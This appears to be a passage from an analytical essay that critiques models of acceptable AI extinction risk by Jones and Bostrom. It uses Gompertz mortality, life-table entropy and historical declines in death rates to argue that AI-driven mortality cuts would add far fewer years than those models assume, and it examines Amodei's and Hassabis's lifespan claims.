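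A planner who cares about humanity as a whole has less reason to treat the two as equal, and Jones concedes that many people don't. His planner treats them as equal because births in the model are proportional to population. If a tenth of the people die, there are a tenth fewer births every year afterwards, and the population never recovers.

If the number of births is fixed, as in his reply about population growth, later generations replace the people who died. With the discounting and birth rate used above, killing a tenth of the population is then only about two thirds as bad for the planner as a 10 percent chance of extinction. Without discounting, the extinction risk is incomparably worse, because the population never recovers from extinction. The fixed-birth example answers the objection about population growth, but it undermines the claim that mortality and extinction risk are in the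 same units.

The cutoff falls quickly if extinction is worse than the sum of the individual losses. Suppose the planner also values humanity's survival for its own sake, as much as everything else in the world without AI, which is worth 325 in Jones's formula. With gamma at 2 and a halved death rate, the world without AI is then worth 650 and the world with AI is worth 783 if humanity survives, so the cutoff drops from 29 to 17 percent. If survival is worth ten times as much as everything else, the cutoff is 3.6 percent, which is lower than the cutoff for growth alone in the original model.

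Bostrom's rule favours the gamble no more than it favours a bargain in which 97 percent of people die tomorrow so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. The average under that bargain is 42 years each, which is more than 40. Bostrom allows for this reading in a footnote, where he says the probability of doom could more generally mean the "expected fraction of the human population that dies" at launch. Almost everyone would consider such a massacre monstrous. Yet it would leave about 240 million survivors, who could have children and rebuild, while a gamble with a 97 percent risk would probably leave nobody. For anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the gamble seems worse.

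One reply is that the rule was never meant to show what is acceptable. Bostrom claims only that launching would raise life expectancy under his assumptions, and he writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. One could also argue that deliberately killing people is worse than letting a risky technology develop, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. And a massacre by lottery would give everyone the same chance but very unequal outcomes, whereas in the gamble everyone shares the same fate. These differences are good reasons to think the massacre is worse than the arithmetic implies, but they appeal to values that the rule leaves out, and they don't show that the gamble is acceptable.

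The problem remains in Bostrom's models of timing. Suppose the initial risk is 50 percent and safety research reduces the remaining risk by 5 percent a year. Under his formula without discounting, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is still 32 percent. Waiting several more decades would reduce the risk to a few percent, but most of the people the model counts would die in the meantime.

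In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to counting only people who are alive today, since many of them care about future generations. Bostrom considers people's concern for others, but only for those already alive, and he leaves the interests of future people for later work. A possible defence is that voters and governments also give little weight to people who haven't been conceived yet. Häggström also thinks the model misrepresents what living people want for themselves. He expects that the average person, if asked what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would find the question absurd and wouldn't accept even 1 percent. He has no survey to support this, but Bostrom's estimates don't settle it either, because they describe how people value extra years of their own lives, not whether they would risk everyone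 else's.

Häggström's other objection is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. He argues that developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before they build superintelligence. A larger fall in mortality might persuade more people to agree, but no reduction would be large enough to replace their agreement.

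## What would halving every death rate do to life expectancy?

Halving every death rate would raise American life expectancy from 79 years to about 87. In Jones's model it doubles life expectancy, which would happen only if the risk of dying were the same at every age. But the risk doubles about every eight years through adult life, so someone who escapes death at 75 faces twice the danger at 83. Accounting for this lowers the acceptable extinction risk in Jones's model from 29 percent to around 10 percent.

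### The Gompertz formula

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz told the Royal Society that death rates rise exponentially over much of adult life, as Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, recounts. His formula is:

death rate at age x = a × e^(bx)

Here e is the constant of about 2.718, a sets the overall level of mortality, and b sets how fast the death rate rises with age. Researchers often use b as a measure of the rate of ageing. The death rate doubles every ln 2 / b years, where ln 2 is about 0.693, so it doubles every 7.7 years when b is 0.09.

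The value of 0.09 fits recent American data. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* finds that death rates for US men between 2010 and 2019 rise exponentially from age 40, with a b of about 0.085. In the 2024 life table of Arias and colleagues, the chance of dying within a year rises from 0.39 percent at 50 to 13.8 percent at 90, which also implies a b of about 0.09. With b at 0.09 and a at 0.0000378, life expectancy at birth is 80 years.

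### What a uniform cut does

Halving the death rate at every age means replacing a with a/2. Under the formula, the death rate doubles with every 7.7 years of age, so halving it gives everyone the death rate of a person 7.7 years younger. An 80-year-old would face the risk that a 72-year-old faces now.

Someone who reaches age 7.7 under the halved rates faces the same risks from then on as a newborn did under the old rates, and can therefore expect to live another 80 years. Almost nobody dies before 7.7 in the formula, so life expectancy rises from 80 to 87.7 years.

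By the same reasoning, dividing every death rate by k adds ln(k)/b years, so each halving adds another 7.7 years. Both cases in the table start at 80 years.

| Cut in every death rate | Life expectancy, constant death rate | Life expectancy, Gompertz with b = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89 | 81 |
| 25% | 107 | 83 |
| 50% | 160 | 88 |
| 75% | 320 | 95 |
| 90% | 800 | 106 |
| 97% | 2,667 | 119 |
| 99.93% | 107,000 | 160 |

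The last row shows the uniform cut needed to double life expectancy. Death rates would have to be about 1,300 times lower, which takes more than ten halvings. An 80-year-old would then have less than half the yearly risk of dying that 10-year-olds have today, and 10-year-olds have the lowest death rate of any age in the 2024 table.

If the 97 percent cut in Bostrom's main case were applied to real death rates at every age, people would live about 119 years on average, far less than the 1,400 he assumes.

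### Slowing the rise instead

Lowering b raises life expectancy much more than lowering a does. If b fell by half, to 0.045, and a stayed the same, death rates would double every 15.4 years of age, and an 80-year-old would have the death rate that a 40-year-old has now.

If people reached each level of risk at twice the age, life expectancy would be about 145 years, a little less than double. They would also spend twice as long at each level, so the risk would add up as if death rates had doubled. Doubling death rates lowers life expectancy from 80 to 72.3 years, and twice 72.3 is about 145.

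This figure assumes slower ageing from birth. If the slowdown began at 50, a 50-year-old's remaining life expectancy would rise by 18 years, from about 32 to 50. The starting age matters for Bostrom's count of people already alive.

Changing b while leaving a alone may also be unrealistic. *A Comparative Analysis of Aging Across Causes of Death* warns that estimates of the two vary together (the Strehler–Mildvan correlation), which makes real differences in the rate of ageing hard to identify. If a doubled while b halved, life expectancy would be about 129 years instead of 145. A later section discusses whether any treatment can slow human ageing.

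### Checking the formula against real death rates

The formula is only an approximation, so we can also halve every death rate in an actual life table. The share of people surviving to each age then becomes the square root of the old share. In the 2024 US table, 59.0 percent of people reach 80. At half the death rates, 76.8 percent would, since the square root of 0.590 is 0.768, and the share reaching 100 would rise from 2.1 to 14.5 percent.

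Adding up the new survival curve gives a life expectancy of about 86.9 years, up from 79.0. The table ends at 100, so the years after that are an estimate. The gain of 7.9 years is close to the formula's 7.7. About five of the years gained come after age 80.

Differences between men and women provide another check on the formula. Keyfitz (1977), in *What Difference Would It Make If Cancer Were Eradicated?*, observed that men's death rates were about 50 percent higher than women's in countries with low mortality, yet women's life expectancy was only about 10 percent longer. The formula predicts a 4.5-year gap in life expectancy for a 50 percent difference in death rates. In the US in 2024, the gap was 4.9 years, and a 65-year-old man was 57 percent more likely to die within the year than a woman of the same age.

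The formula is inaccurate for young people. The US table has 553 deaths in the first year of life for every 100,000 births, while the formula predicts about 4. According to *On the heterogeneity of human populations as reflected by mortality dynamics*, the death rate is lowest at around age 10, and accidents and other external causes then produce a bump between 10 and 35. At age 20, the American death rate is about three times the formula's prediction. A common correction, found in *Male mortality rates mirror mortality rates of older females*, adds a constant to account for deaths that don't depend on age. These errors hardly affect the result, since preventing every death before age 20 would add less than a year to American life expectancy.

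Death rates after 80 appear to rise more slowly than the formula predicts and may eventually level off, but *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes the low recorded rates to faulty records. If death rates do level off, large cuts in mortality would add more years than the formula predicts, because many more people would reach those ages. The effect is small if death rates are halved, because only about one person in seven would then reach 100.

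### Why curing one disease adds so few years

Cancer is one of the diseases Jones thinks AI might cure. Keyfitz calculated that, at the death rates of 1964, eliminating it would have raised American men's life expectancy by only 2.265 years, or 3 percent, even though it caused about 18 percent of their deaths.

Keyfitz calls this the Taeuber paradox, after the demographer Conrad Taeuber. In the first year after a cure, deaths would fall by almost the full 18 percent, because few of those saved would die of anything else so soon. But they would then grow older and face heart disease, strokes and the other illnesses of old age, and deaths would climb back. The gain from a cure depends on how long the people it saves live before something else kills them. Curing tuberculosis added many years because the disease killed young people. The main remaining causes of death kill people at similar ages,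 so each cure adds less.

More recent estimates are similar. The US National Center for Health Statistics calculated the effect of eliminating cancer using death rates from 1999 to 2001. Demo Memo (2013), a demographics blog, reports that this would add 3.2 years to the average life, and 14.6 years to the lives of people who would otherwise have died of cancer. The two figures are consistent, because the centre's report, *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001*, puts the lifetime chance of dying of cancer at 22 percent, and 22 percent of 14.6 is 3.2.

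A cure can therefore greatly benefit the people it saves while barely changing average life expectancy. ITIF's *Eliminating cancer deaths generate 186 trillion total economic benefits* (2026) summarises a paper by Stephen Moore and Tomas Philipson, who estimate that ending US cancer deaths by 2030 would prevent 30.7 million deaths over the following 35 years and save 380 million years of life, or about 12 years per death prevented.

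Heart disease kills more people than cancer, but it tends to kill about ten years later, according to Keyfitz. *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* estimates that eliminating heart disease would add 2.77 years to life expectancy in Liangshan, a poor prefecture in China, compared with 1.78 years for eliminating cancer. Liangshan may not be a good guide to rich countries. The American report puts the lifetime chance of dying of heart disease at 31 percent. If curing it reduced death rates by 31 percent at every age, the Gompertz formula would give a gain of about 4 years.

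Cancer and heart disease together account for 53 percent of American deaths in that report. Curing both would therefore roughly halve the death rate, adding about 8 years to life expectancy according to the formula. Jones's example of what AI might achieve closely matches the size of his mortality cut, but it would fall far short of doubling life expectancy.

More ambitious programmes would also have modest effects. *The Impact of 51 Risk Factors on Life Expectancy in Canada* estimates that eliminating all 51 factors, including smoking and high blood pressure, would add 6.26 years to life expectancy for men and 5.05 for women. Olshansky, Carnes and Cassel estimated in *In Search of Methuselah* (1990) that curing the major degenerative diseases would reduce overall mortality by 75 percent, and concluded that life expectancy at birth was very unlikely to exceed 85. American life expectancy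 was about 75 at the time. By the formula, raising it to 85 would take a 59 percent cut in death rates at every age, which is most of the 75 percent reduction they estimated from those cures.

All these estimates assume that causes of death are independent, meaning that a person saved from cancer is otherwise as healthy as anyone else of the same age. Keyfitz thought people with cancer were probably more prone to other diseases too, so he regarded his figures as upper limits. He also suspected that cancer and heart disease might both result from the same ageing of the body's cells, in which case, he wrote, "the proper entity to attack is the process of aging itself."

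### Life-table entropy

Keyfitz's general measure, now known as life-table entropy and written H, is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when every death rate falls by 1 percent. If l(x) is the share of people alive at age x, then:

H = −∫ l(x) ln l(x) dx / ∫ l(x) dx

The denominator of H is life expectancy, and its value depends on how widely deaths are spread across ages. If everyone died at exactly 75, H would be 0, because the death rate before 75 would already be zero and a small proportional cut would still leave death at 75 certain. If the number of survivors fell in a straight line from birth, H would be 0.5. If the death rate were the same at every age, H would be 1, so a 1 percent cut in mortality would raise life expectancy by 1 percent. Jones's and Bostrom's simple models imply an H of 1.

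Keyfitz's figures give an H of 0.33 for American men in 1930 and 0.21 in 1964. The 2024 table gives about 0.15 for both sexes together. As fewer people die young, deaths become concentrated at older ages, and the same proportional cut in mortality adds less to life expectancy. When mortality follows the Gompertz formula, H is close to 1/(b × life expectancy), which is 0.14 for a life expectancy of 80.

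H is most accurate for small changes in death rates. For a halving, an H of 0.15 implies a 7.5 percent increase in life expectancy (0.15 × 50 percent), while the full calculation gives 10 percent. Both are far below the 100 percent increase that would follow if the death rate were the same at every age.

### What this does to the risk cutoff

The quickest way to correct Jones's result is to keep his constant death rate but change the size of the gain. Instead of rising from 100 years to 200, life expectancy rises from 100 to 108, which corresponds to a death rate of 0.926 percent. In the formula from the previous section, with risk aversion of 2 and growth of 10 percent a year, the value of success is then:

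U = 7/0.01926 − 1/0.11926 = 355.1

The cutoff is 1 − 325/355.1, or 8.5 percent, which is less than a third of Jones's figure. If life expectancy rises by 10 percent, from 100 to 110 years, instead of by 8 years, the cutoff is 9.3 percent. With risk aversion of 3, the cutoff for the 8-year gain is 5.5 percent, compared with Jones's 26.5 percent.

This shortcut gets the timing of the gain wrong. A constant death rate of 0.926 percent means 7 percent fewer deaths in the first year, whereas halving real death rates would prevent half of that year's deaths. The number of deaths would then rise again as the population aged. Discounting gives more weight to early years, so the shortcut understates the benefit.

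The shortcut also uses Jones's assumption that births rise in proportion to the population. Most of the people saved would be past having children, so holding the number of births constant is more realistic. The effect can then be calculated age by age. Suppose the population starts with the mix of ages that the 2024 US death rates would eventually produce, and AI halves all those rates at once. The population would be about 3 percent larger after 5 years, 5 percent after 10, 7 percent after 20 and eventually 10 percent. With a 2 percent discount rate, as in the earlier calculation with fixed births, the value of success is about 368 and the cutoff is about 12 percent.

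| Assumption about mortality, with 10% growth and risk aversion of 2 | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| No change in death rates | 4.9% |
| Shortcut: life expectancy rises from 100 to 108 years | 8.5% |
| US death rates halved at every age, births fixed | about 12% |
| Constant death rate halved, births fixed | 21% |
| Constant death rate halved, births rise with population (Jones) | 29% |

The calculation behind the 12 percent figure uses an older population than the actual US one, so the gain would take longer to appear. It also counts a year of life at 90 as equal to one at 30. Most of the extra years come in old age, and they might be worth less if halving death rates didn't also make old people healthier.

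Under Bostrom's simple rule, the cutoff for a halving is 50 percent if the death rate is constant, but with real death rates it depends on how old people are.

| Age | Remaining years, US rates of 2024 | Remaining years, rates halved | Risk at which life expectancy is unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0 | 86.9 | 9% |
| 20 | 59.7 | 67.3 | 11% |
| 40 | 41.0 | 48.0 | 15% |
| 65 | 19.7 | 25.3 | 22% |
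| 80 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 30% |

Old people would gain fewer years than young people from halved death rates, but they also have fewer years to lose to extinction, so the gamble is better for them. Halving every death rate at a 20 percent risk of extinction would raise the life expectancy of the average 80-year-old and lower that of the average 40-year-old. A model that assumes the same death rate at every age can't show this conflict.

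## What do AI developers claim about medicine and lifespan?

Some heads of AI companies expect far more from AI than the eight years that halving every death rate would add. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has written that AI could double the human lifespan, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said that the end of disease may be within reach. Bostrom cites Amodei's essay to support his assumption about rejuvenation. These claims cover faster discovery in biology, cures for most diseases, and a longer maximum lifespan. Amodei argues for faster discovery in detail, but the claim about maximum lifespan rests mostly on extending a trend.

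### Amodei's argument

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He uses the term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. It would have no body but could direct laboratory robots and human staff. He therefore thinks of it as a biologist who designs and runs experiments, while sceptics tend to picture a tool for analysing other people's data.

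His first premise is that a small number of discoveries, about one a year, arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are ways of measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CRISPR, a tool for editing genes.

His second premise is that with many more talented researchers, these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene editor. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AI researchers could pursue them at once.

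This evidence comes from looking back at successes. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would still have had to find out which of bacteria's many curious features mattered, even though the usefulness of CRISPR seems obvious now. Scientists who succeed repeatedly may also do so partly because a first success attracts money and staff. The argument makes a large speed-up plausible but doesn't show that it would be tenfold.

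Ten times the usual pace for five to ten years would give 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He says it might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95 percent or more, prevent Alzheimer's and most genetic disease, greatly improve the treatment of heart disease and diabetes, and double lifespans to 150. He also says the list is "not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

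### What could slow it down

Amodei predicts a tenfold speed-up and not a hundredfold one because he thinks intelligence alone is not enough. Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments months, and human studies years or decades. Biological data is often too poor to isolate one effect from thousands of others, and the body is so complex that it is hard to change one part predictably. Clinical trials and regulation add delay, although he expects very effective drugs to pass through them quickly.

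Steps that AI can't hurry could also hold the speed-up well below tenfold. Suppose these steps take up 40 percent of the time needed to develop a treatment, and AI does everything else ten times as fast. The total time falls to 46 percent of what it was (40 plus 6), so each treatment arrives only about twice as fast. Amodei answers that slow steps delay results without limiting how many projects can run at once. If AI starts ten times as many projects, ten times as many treatments eventually arrive, a few years late. This works for independent projects, but not where each experiment has to build on the last. He acknowledges this problem, which is worst for drugs against ageing, whose effects take decades to appear.

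Niko McCarty of the science publisher Asimov Press thinks the obstacles come earlier. McCarty writes in *Levers for Biological Progress* that biologists often can't predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet hundreds of its genes have unknown functions. Inserting DNA into cells, a step in almost every molecular biology experiment, takes up to a week. One laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket was ruining a project. McCarty concludes that biologists need faster experiments and better measurements before AI can be much use, partly because AI needs better data to learn from.

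Amodei could reply that he expects AI to speed up the invention of better tools, since most of the discoveries on his list are tools. McCarty agrees that AI would help, but describes a chicken-and-egg problem. They disagree about whether AI can improve the tools quickly while the data is still poor.

Other critics, replying to Amodei on the online forum LessWrong, think he is too cautious. They argue that AI wouldn't stop improving at the level of the best humans, and that robots could speed up laboratory work at least tenfold. Amodei expects AI to keep getting smarter but thinks factors other than intelligence would limit the effect, though he hasn't estimated by how much.

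Even on Amodei's schedule, the benefits arrive five to ten years later than in Jones's and Bostrom's models. At the current 62 million deaths a year, 310 to 620 million people would die in that time, or about 4 to 8 percent of the world's population. Amodei adds in a footnote that AI might double the lifespan in this period without anyone knowing it yet. He therefore thinks medicine may need reliable biomarkers of ageing, which are measurements that quickly show whether a treatment is working.

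### Later statements

Amodei repeated the claim at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 23 January 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* quotes him as saying that "a doubling of the human lifespan is not at all crazy" and that AI might achieve it in five to ten years "if we really get this AI stuff right." He reasoned that AI could fit a century of biology into that time, and that a century might be enough to double the lifespan. He asked listeners to accept the second premise and offered no separate evidence for it. Four days later, *Artificial Intelligence Can Double Human Lifespan* (Navapriya, 2025) reported the claim as a doubling by 2030, although Amodei's five to ten years start only when powerful AI exists.

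He was vaguer in his 2026 essay on AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects a century of progress in a decade and writes that "it is possible that we will greatly increase the human lifespan", but gives no figure in that passage. He includes longer lives among the changes that could destabilise society by coming too fast. He thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away but could also take considerably longer.

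Hassabis talks about disease more than lifespan. He shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and runs Isomorphic, a company that uses AI to design drugs. In April 2025 he discussed AI and medicine in an interview on the television programme 60 Minutes. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reports his view that the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. Fanatical Futurist's *Biotech and enhanced humans* (2025) quotes his answer as "I think that's within reach. Maybe within the next decade or so". But he also said there that "one day maybe we can cure all diseases", and he wrote in a post about the interview that AI might "perhaps one day even solve all disease". ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years* reproduces that post under a headline that drops the "perhaps one day".

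In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis says that a drug takes ten years on average to develop and that only about 10 percent succeed. He hoped Isomorphic's first cancer drugs would move towards human trials by the end of the year. But the description of a June interview, CEO Interviews' *The AI Breakthrough That Will Change Everything* (2026), presents him as believing that AI will help cure every disease within a decade.

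Both men run companies that sell AI, which gives them a reason to stress its benefits. Amodei says he has mostly talked about risks because AI companies can sound like propagandists when they promote the benefits. The two men's confidence is weak evidence on its own, though they may still be right.

### Curing diseases is not the same as doubling lifespans

Even curing most diseases would add a limited number of years if ageing continued as before. The Gompertz formula gives a rough estimate of how each claim would change life expectancy from a baseline of 80 years.

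| What AI achieves | Life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|
| Cures for cancer and heart disease | about 88 |
| 50 years of progress, with every death rate falling 2 percent a year | 91 |
| 100 years of progress, with every death rate falling 2 percent a year | 102 |
| 95 percent fewer deaths from every cause at every age | 113 |
| Ageing at half the present speed from birth | 145 |

Amodei says cancer deaths have recently fallen by 2 percent a year and concludes that medicine is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that rate, cancer deaths would fall by 87 percent over a century, which justifies "most." The 95 percent reduction he discusses would take about 148 years.

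The table applies the same 2 percent to every cause of death and compresses the progress as Amodei proposes. Life expectancy rises by 11 to 22 years, so if he is right about faster discovery, the gain would be something like the extra 20 years in Bostrom's modest case. Even if AI did to every cause of death what Amodei hopes it will do to cancer, people would live to about 113 on average. Reaching 150 would require either cutting every death rate by 99.8 percent, if done by curing diseases alone, or slowing ageing by slightly more than half, starting at birth.

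Bostrom's 1,400-year figure would require rejuvenation as well as cures for disease. If medicine cured most diseases within ten years, nearly everyone could still die by 130. *…it will actually be possible to cure most human disease*, a 2026 LessWrong post, introduces Bostrom's assumption after the prediction in its title, so a reader could easily take the prediction as evidence for the assumption.

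### Does the trend lead to 150?

Amodei justifies the doubling by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the 20th century, so another doubling would be "on trend". The history is roughly right: *How humanity doubled life expectancy in a century*, the Royal Australian Air Force's summary of a talk by the writer Steven Johnson, gives a rise in the world average from the mid-30s to just over 70 in a hundred years. But one doubling doesn't establish a trend of doubling every century. Going back at that rate, life expectancy would have been 20 in 1800 and 10 in 1700, which is too short for a population to sustain itself.

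A more cautious way to extend the figures is to add the same number of years each century. Amodei's own numbers show a gain of 35 years, and another 35 would raise life expectancy from 75 to 110. Economics from the Top Down's *The Human Lifespan Probably has an Upper Limit … and Why That’s Good* (2026) uses a slower pace of a quarter of a year per year, which would bring global life expectancy to 91 by 2100 and past 150 only in the middle of the 24th century. The blog considers even this almost certainly a fantasy. At that pace, Amodei would need about three centuries of progress to reach 150, instead of one. He says he is open to the idea that AI could deliver a thousand years' worth of progress in five to ten years, but his main prediction is 50 to 100 years' worth.

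A bigger problem is that the earlier gains came mostly from preventing premature deaths in childhood, as Amodei himself says. If three in ten babies die soon after birth and everyone else lives to 57, life expectancy is about 40. Saving all the babies raises it to 57, although nobody lives longer than 57, and no later generation can repeat that gain. In the United States, 99 percent of newborns already reach 20.

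Amodei replies, in another footnote, that smooth trends in complex things are always made up of very different parts. He therefore expects scientists to find a way to continue this one, even though slowing ageing is unlike curing infections. The 20th-century rise gives this some support. Peter Attia MD, a medical website, attributes it to sanitation, lower infant mortality, antibiotics and preventive treatment of heart disease. These helped different people at different ages, and life expectancy kept rising as the main source of gains changed. But the argument supports a continued rise of a few years per decade much better than a second doubling. It also depends on finding another source of gains, and slower ageing would be the first to change how long people can live, not just how many reach old age.

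An average of 150 would mean that the typical person lived 28 years longer than Jeanne Calment, who holds the record. According to dw2blog, advocates of building superintelligence quickly point out that nobody has reached 120 this century. They use this to argue that unaided human scientists have achieved almost nothing against ageing and that only superintelligence will. Their argument conflicts with that of Amodei, who supposes that AI would do sooner what humans could do unaided in a hundred years. If humans have made no progress in extending the maximum lifespan, doing the same work ten times as fast gives no reason to expect it to increase. AI would have to discover something that human researchers have not been getting closer to.

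Amodei cites evidence from animals that human lifespan could be extended. He says some drugs raise the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 percent, and some turtles live for 200 years. The turtles show that some species can live that long, but not that a drug could make humans do so. If the rat result carried over fully to people, the record human lifespan would rise from 122 years to between 153 and 183, but the average would rise from 80 to only between 100 and 120. Amodei uses "lifespan" for both the average and the maximum, and this ambiguity may explain part of the appeal of the 150-year figure.

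He also suggests that a lifespan of 150 could bring "escape velocity", when medicine adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Most people alive today could then live as long as they wanted. He says there is no guarantee that this is biologically possible. The encyclopedia article *Longevity escape velocity* reports that the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey gives it a 50 percent chance by the mid-to-late 2030s.

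Escape velocity depends more on the speed of medical progress than on reaching 150. Death rates rise by about 9 percent with each year of age, so they would have to fall by about 9 percent a year, at every age, to keep a person's risk from growing. A 2 percent annual fall sped up tenfold would be about 18 percent a year, which is more than enough while it lasts. But if progress returned to its old pace after a decade, people's risk would start rising again, and the decade would have added about 22 years to their lives.

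## How fast have death rates fallen?

American death rates have fallen by about 1 percent a year since 1900, which halves them every 69 years. To halve them in ten years, AI would have to reduce them by 6.7 percent a year. Even if AI achieved a hundred years of ordinary progress in a decade, as Amodei predicts, life expectancy would rise by only about 17 years, compared with the roughly 75 needed to double it.

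### Rates by age

The American figure comes from the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report*, an annual review of the country's public pension scheme. The trustees apply each year's death rates to the same fixed population, because an ageing country can have more deaths even while death rates fall at every age. This adjusted death rate fell by 71 percent between 1900 and 2024, or 1.00 percent a year. Since 1979 it has fallen by 0.82 percent a year. The Center for Retirement Research's *How Have U.S. Mortality Rates Changed Over Time?* reports a similar fall in men's age-adjusted death rate, from 28 per 1,000 in 1900 to 9 per 1,000 in 2016.

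Death rates have fallen faster in Western Europe in recent decades. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* (Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues, 2026) uses death records from 450 regions in 13 countries, home to about 400 million people, to measure how fast the chance of dying within each age band fell between 1992 and 2019. The last column of the table shows how long mortality would take to halve at each rate.

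| Population and period | Ages | Yearly fall | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1900–2024 | All | 1.00% | 69 |
| US, 1900–2024 | Under 15 | 2.83% | 24 |
| US, 1900–2024 | 65 and over | 0.77% | 90 |
| US, 1979–2024 | All | 0.82% | 84 |
| Western Europe, men, 1992–2019 | 35–54 | 2.3% | 30 |
| Western Europe, men, 1992–2019 | 55–74 | 1.8% | 38 |
| Western Europe, men, 1992–2019 | 75–84 | 1.4% | 49 |
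| Western Europe, women, 1992–2019 | 35–54 | 1.7% | 40 |
| Western Europe, women, 1992–2019 | 55–74 | 1.5% | 46 |
| Western Europe, women, 1992–2019 | 75–84 | 1.6% | 43 |

A 1.5 percent annual fall in death rates is a reasonable benchmark for ordinary progress. It is close to European rates of decline at the ages when most people die, and about twice the long-run rate of decline for Americans over 65.

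### From the young to the old

Child deaths have fallen so far that reducing them further can add little to life expectancy. The American death rate under age 15 is now about 3 percent of what it was in 1900. *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains* (Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas, 2025) breaks down earlier gains in Switzerland, which often has the highest life expectancy in the paper's data. Among Swiss people born between 1900 and 1938, average lifespan rose by 0.52 years with each birth year. Lower mortality before age 5 accounted for 0.24 years of that gain, and lower mortality after 60 for 0.11.

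Andrade and his co-authors expect life expectancy to rise by only 0.20 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000. Ages under 5 account for 0.07 of those years and ages over 60 for 0.09. The gain from ages over 60 has barely changed, but its share of the total has risen from about a fifth to nearly half because the gains at younger ages have shrunk.

According to ABC News' *Don't expect human life expectancy to grow much more, researcher says*, eliminating every death before age 50 would add at most a year and a half to life expectancy in the longest-lived populations. Future gains therefore depend mostly on lowering death rates among old people, which have been the slowest to fall.

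### The fastest episodes

Progress has come in bursts. Antibiotics came into general use during the 1940s, and a Social Security Administration table covering the later part of that period shows American life expectancy rising from 67.4 years in 1948 to 69.7 in 1954, a gain of more than four months a year. Over the next 14 years it rose by only 0.6 years, and for men it fell from 66.7 to 66.6. It then rose faster, from 70.3 years in 1968 to 71.5 in 1973, as deaths from heart disease began to fall.

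Keyfitz's life-table entropy can roughly convert these gains in life expectancy into declines in death rates. With an entropy value between his figures for 1930 and 1964, the gain from 1948 to 1954 corresponds to death rates falling by roughly 2 to 3 percent a year at every age. The same method gives declines of about 0.3 percent a year during the standstill and 1.7 percent a year during the recovery up to 1973.

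A more recent burst of progress came in the 1990s, when men in the tenth of European regions with the shortest lives gained 129 days of life expectancy a year, according to Bonnet and colleagues. Under the Gompertz formula, death rates must fall about 3.2 percent a year to produce a gain that fast. The researchers attribute the catch-up to better living conditions, healthcare and habits, which spread the "cardiovascular revolution" in preventing and treating heart disease, especially to eastern Germany after the fall of the Berlin Wall. These regions were adopting treatments that already existed elsewhere. An AI breakthrough would have to be discovered before anyone could adopt it, so this is a generous precedent for AI.

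Dividing the credit for these episodes is difficult. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2026) lists five main causes of the fall in mortality since 1900:

- antibiotics and immunisation
- clean water and waste removal
- access to basic medical care, including through the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid
- medical advances such as blood pressure drugs and bypass surgery
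- rising living standards

The agency's actuaries don't say how much each cause contributed. New heart treatments, wider insurance and a decline in smoking all arrived in the US within a few decades, so the falling death rate alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from medicine and how much from behaviour.

Researchers have long argued over how much medicine contributed to the fall in mortality. The McKeown thesis attributed the early fall to broad economic and social change, and little of it to medicine or public health. Bonnet and colleagues say that later evidence has overturned this thesis, although the question remains open. At the other extreme, the epidemiologist S. Jay Olshansky, in *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, claims that without any medical interventions life expectancy would be between 30 and 60 years, even if everyone lived healthily. He supports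 this with the historical record, but people in the past also lacked sewers and reliable food. His range is also too wide to give a precise estimate of medicine's share.

These uncertainties matter because AI would act most directly on medicine. If clean water, higher incomes and less smoking produced much of the past decline in death rates, faster drug discovery would speed up only part of any future decline.

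### Is progress slowing?

The case for steady progress rests on record life expectancy, the figure for whichever country leads the world in a given year. Oeppen and Vaupel (2002), in *Broken limits to life expectancy*, found that the record had risen by three months per year for 160 years. They attributed apparent plateaus in individual countries to laggards catching up and leaders falling behind. Experts have repeatedly proposed limits to life expectancy that proved too low, and Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy* reports that these limits were broken within five years of publication on average. A 1928 study put the maximum below 65, a level that New Zealand had already passed.

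However, steady gains in life expectancy get harder to maintain as deaths become concentrated in old age. The Gompertz formula implies that gaining a quarter of a year of life expectancy per year requires death rates at every age to fall by about 2.25 percent a year, nearly three times the long-run rate of decline for Americans over 65. The Social Security Administration also cites later analyses that found record life expectancy has risen more slowly in recent years.

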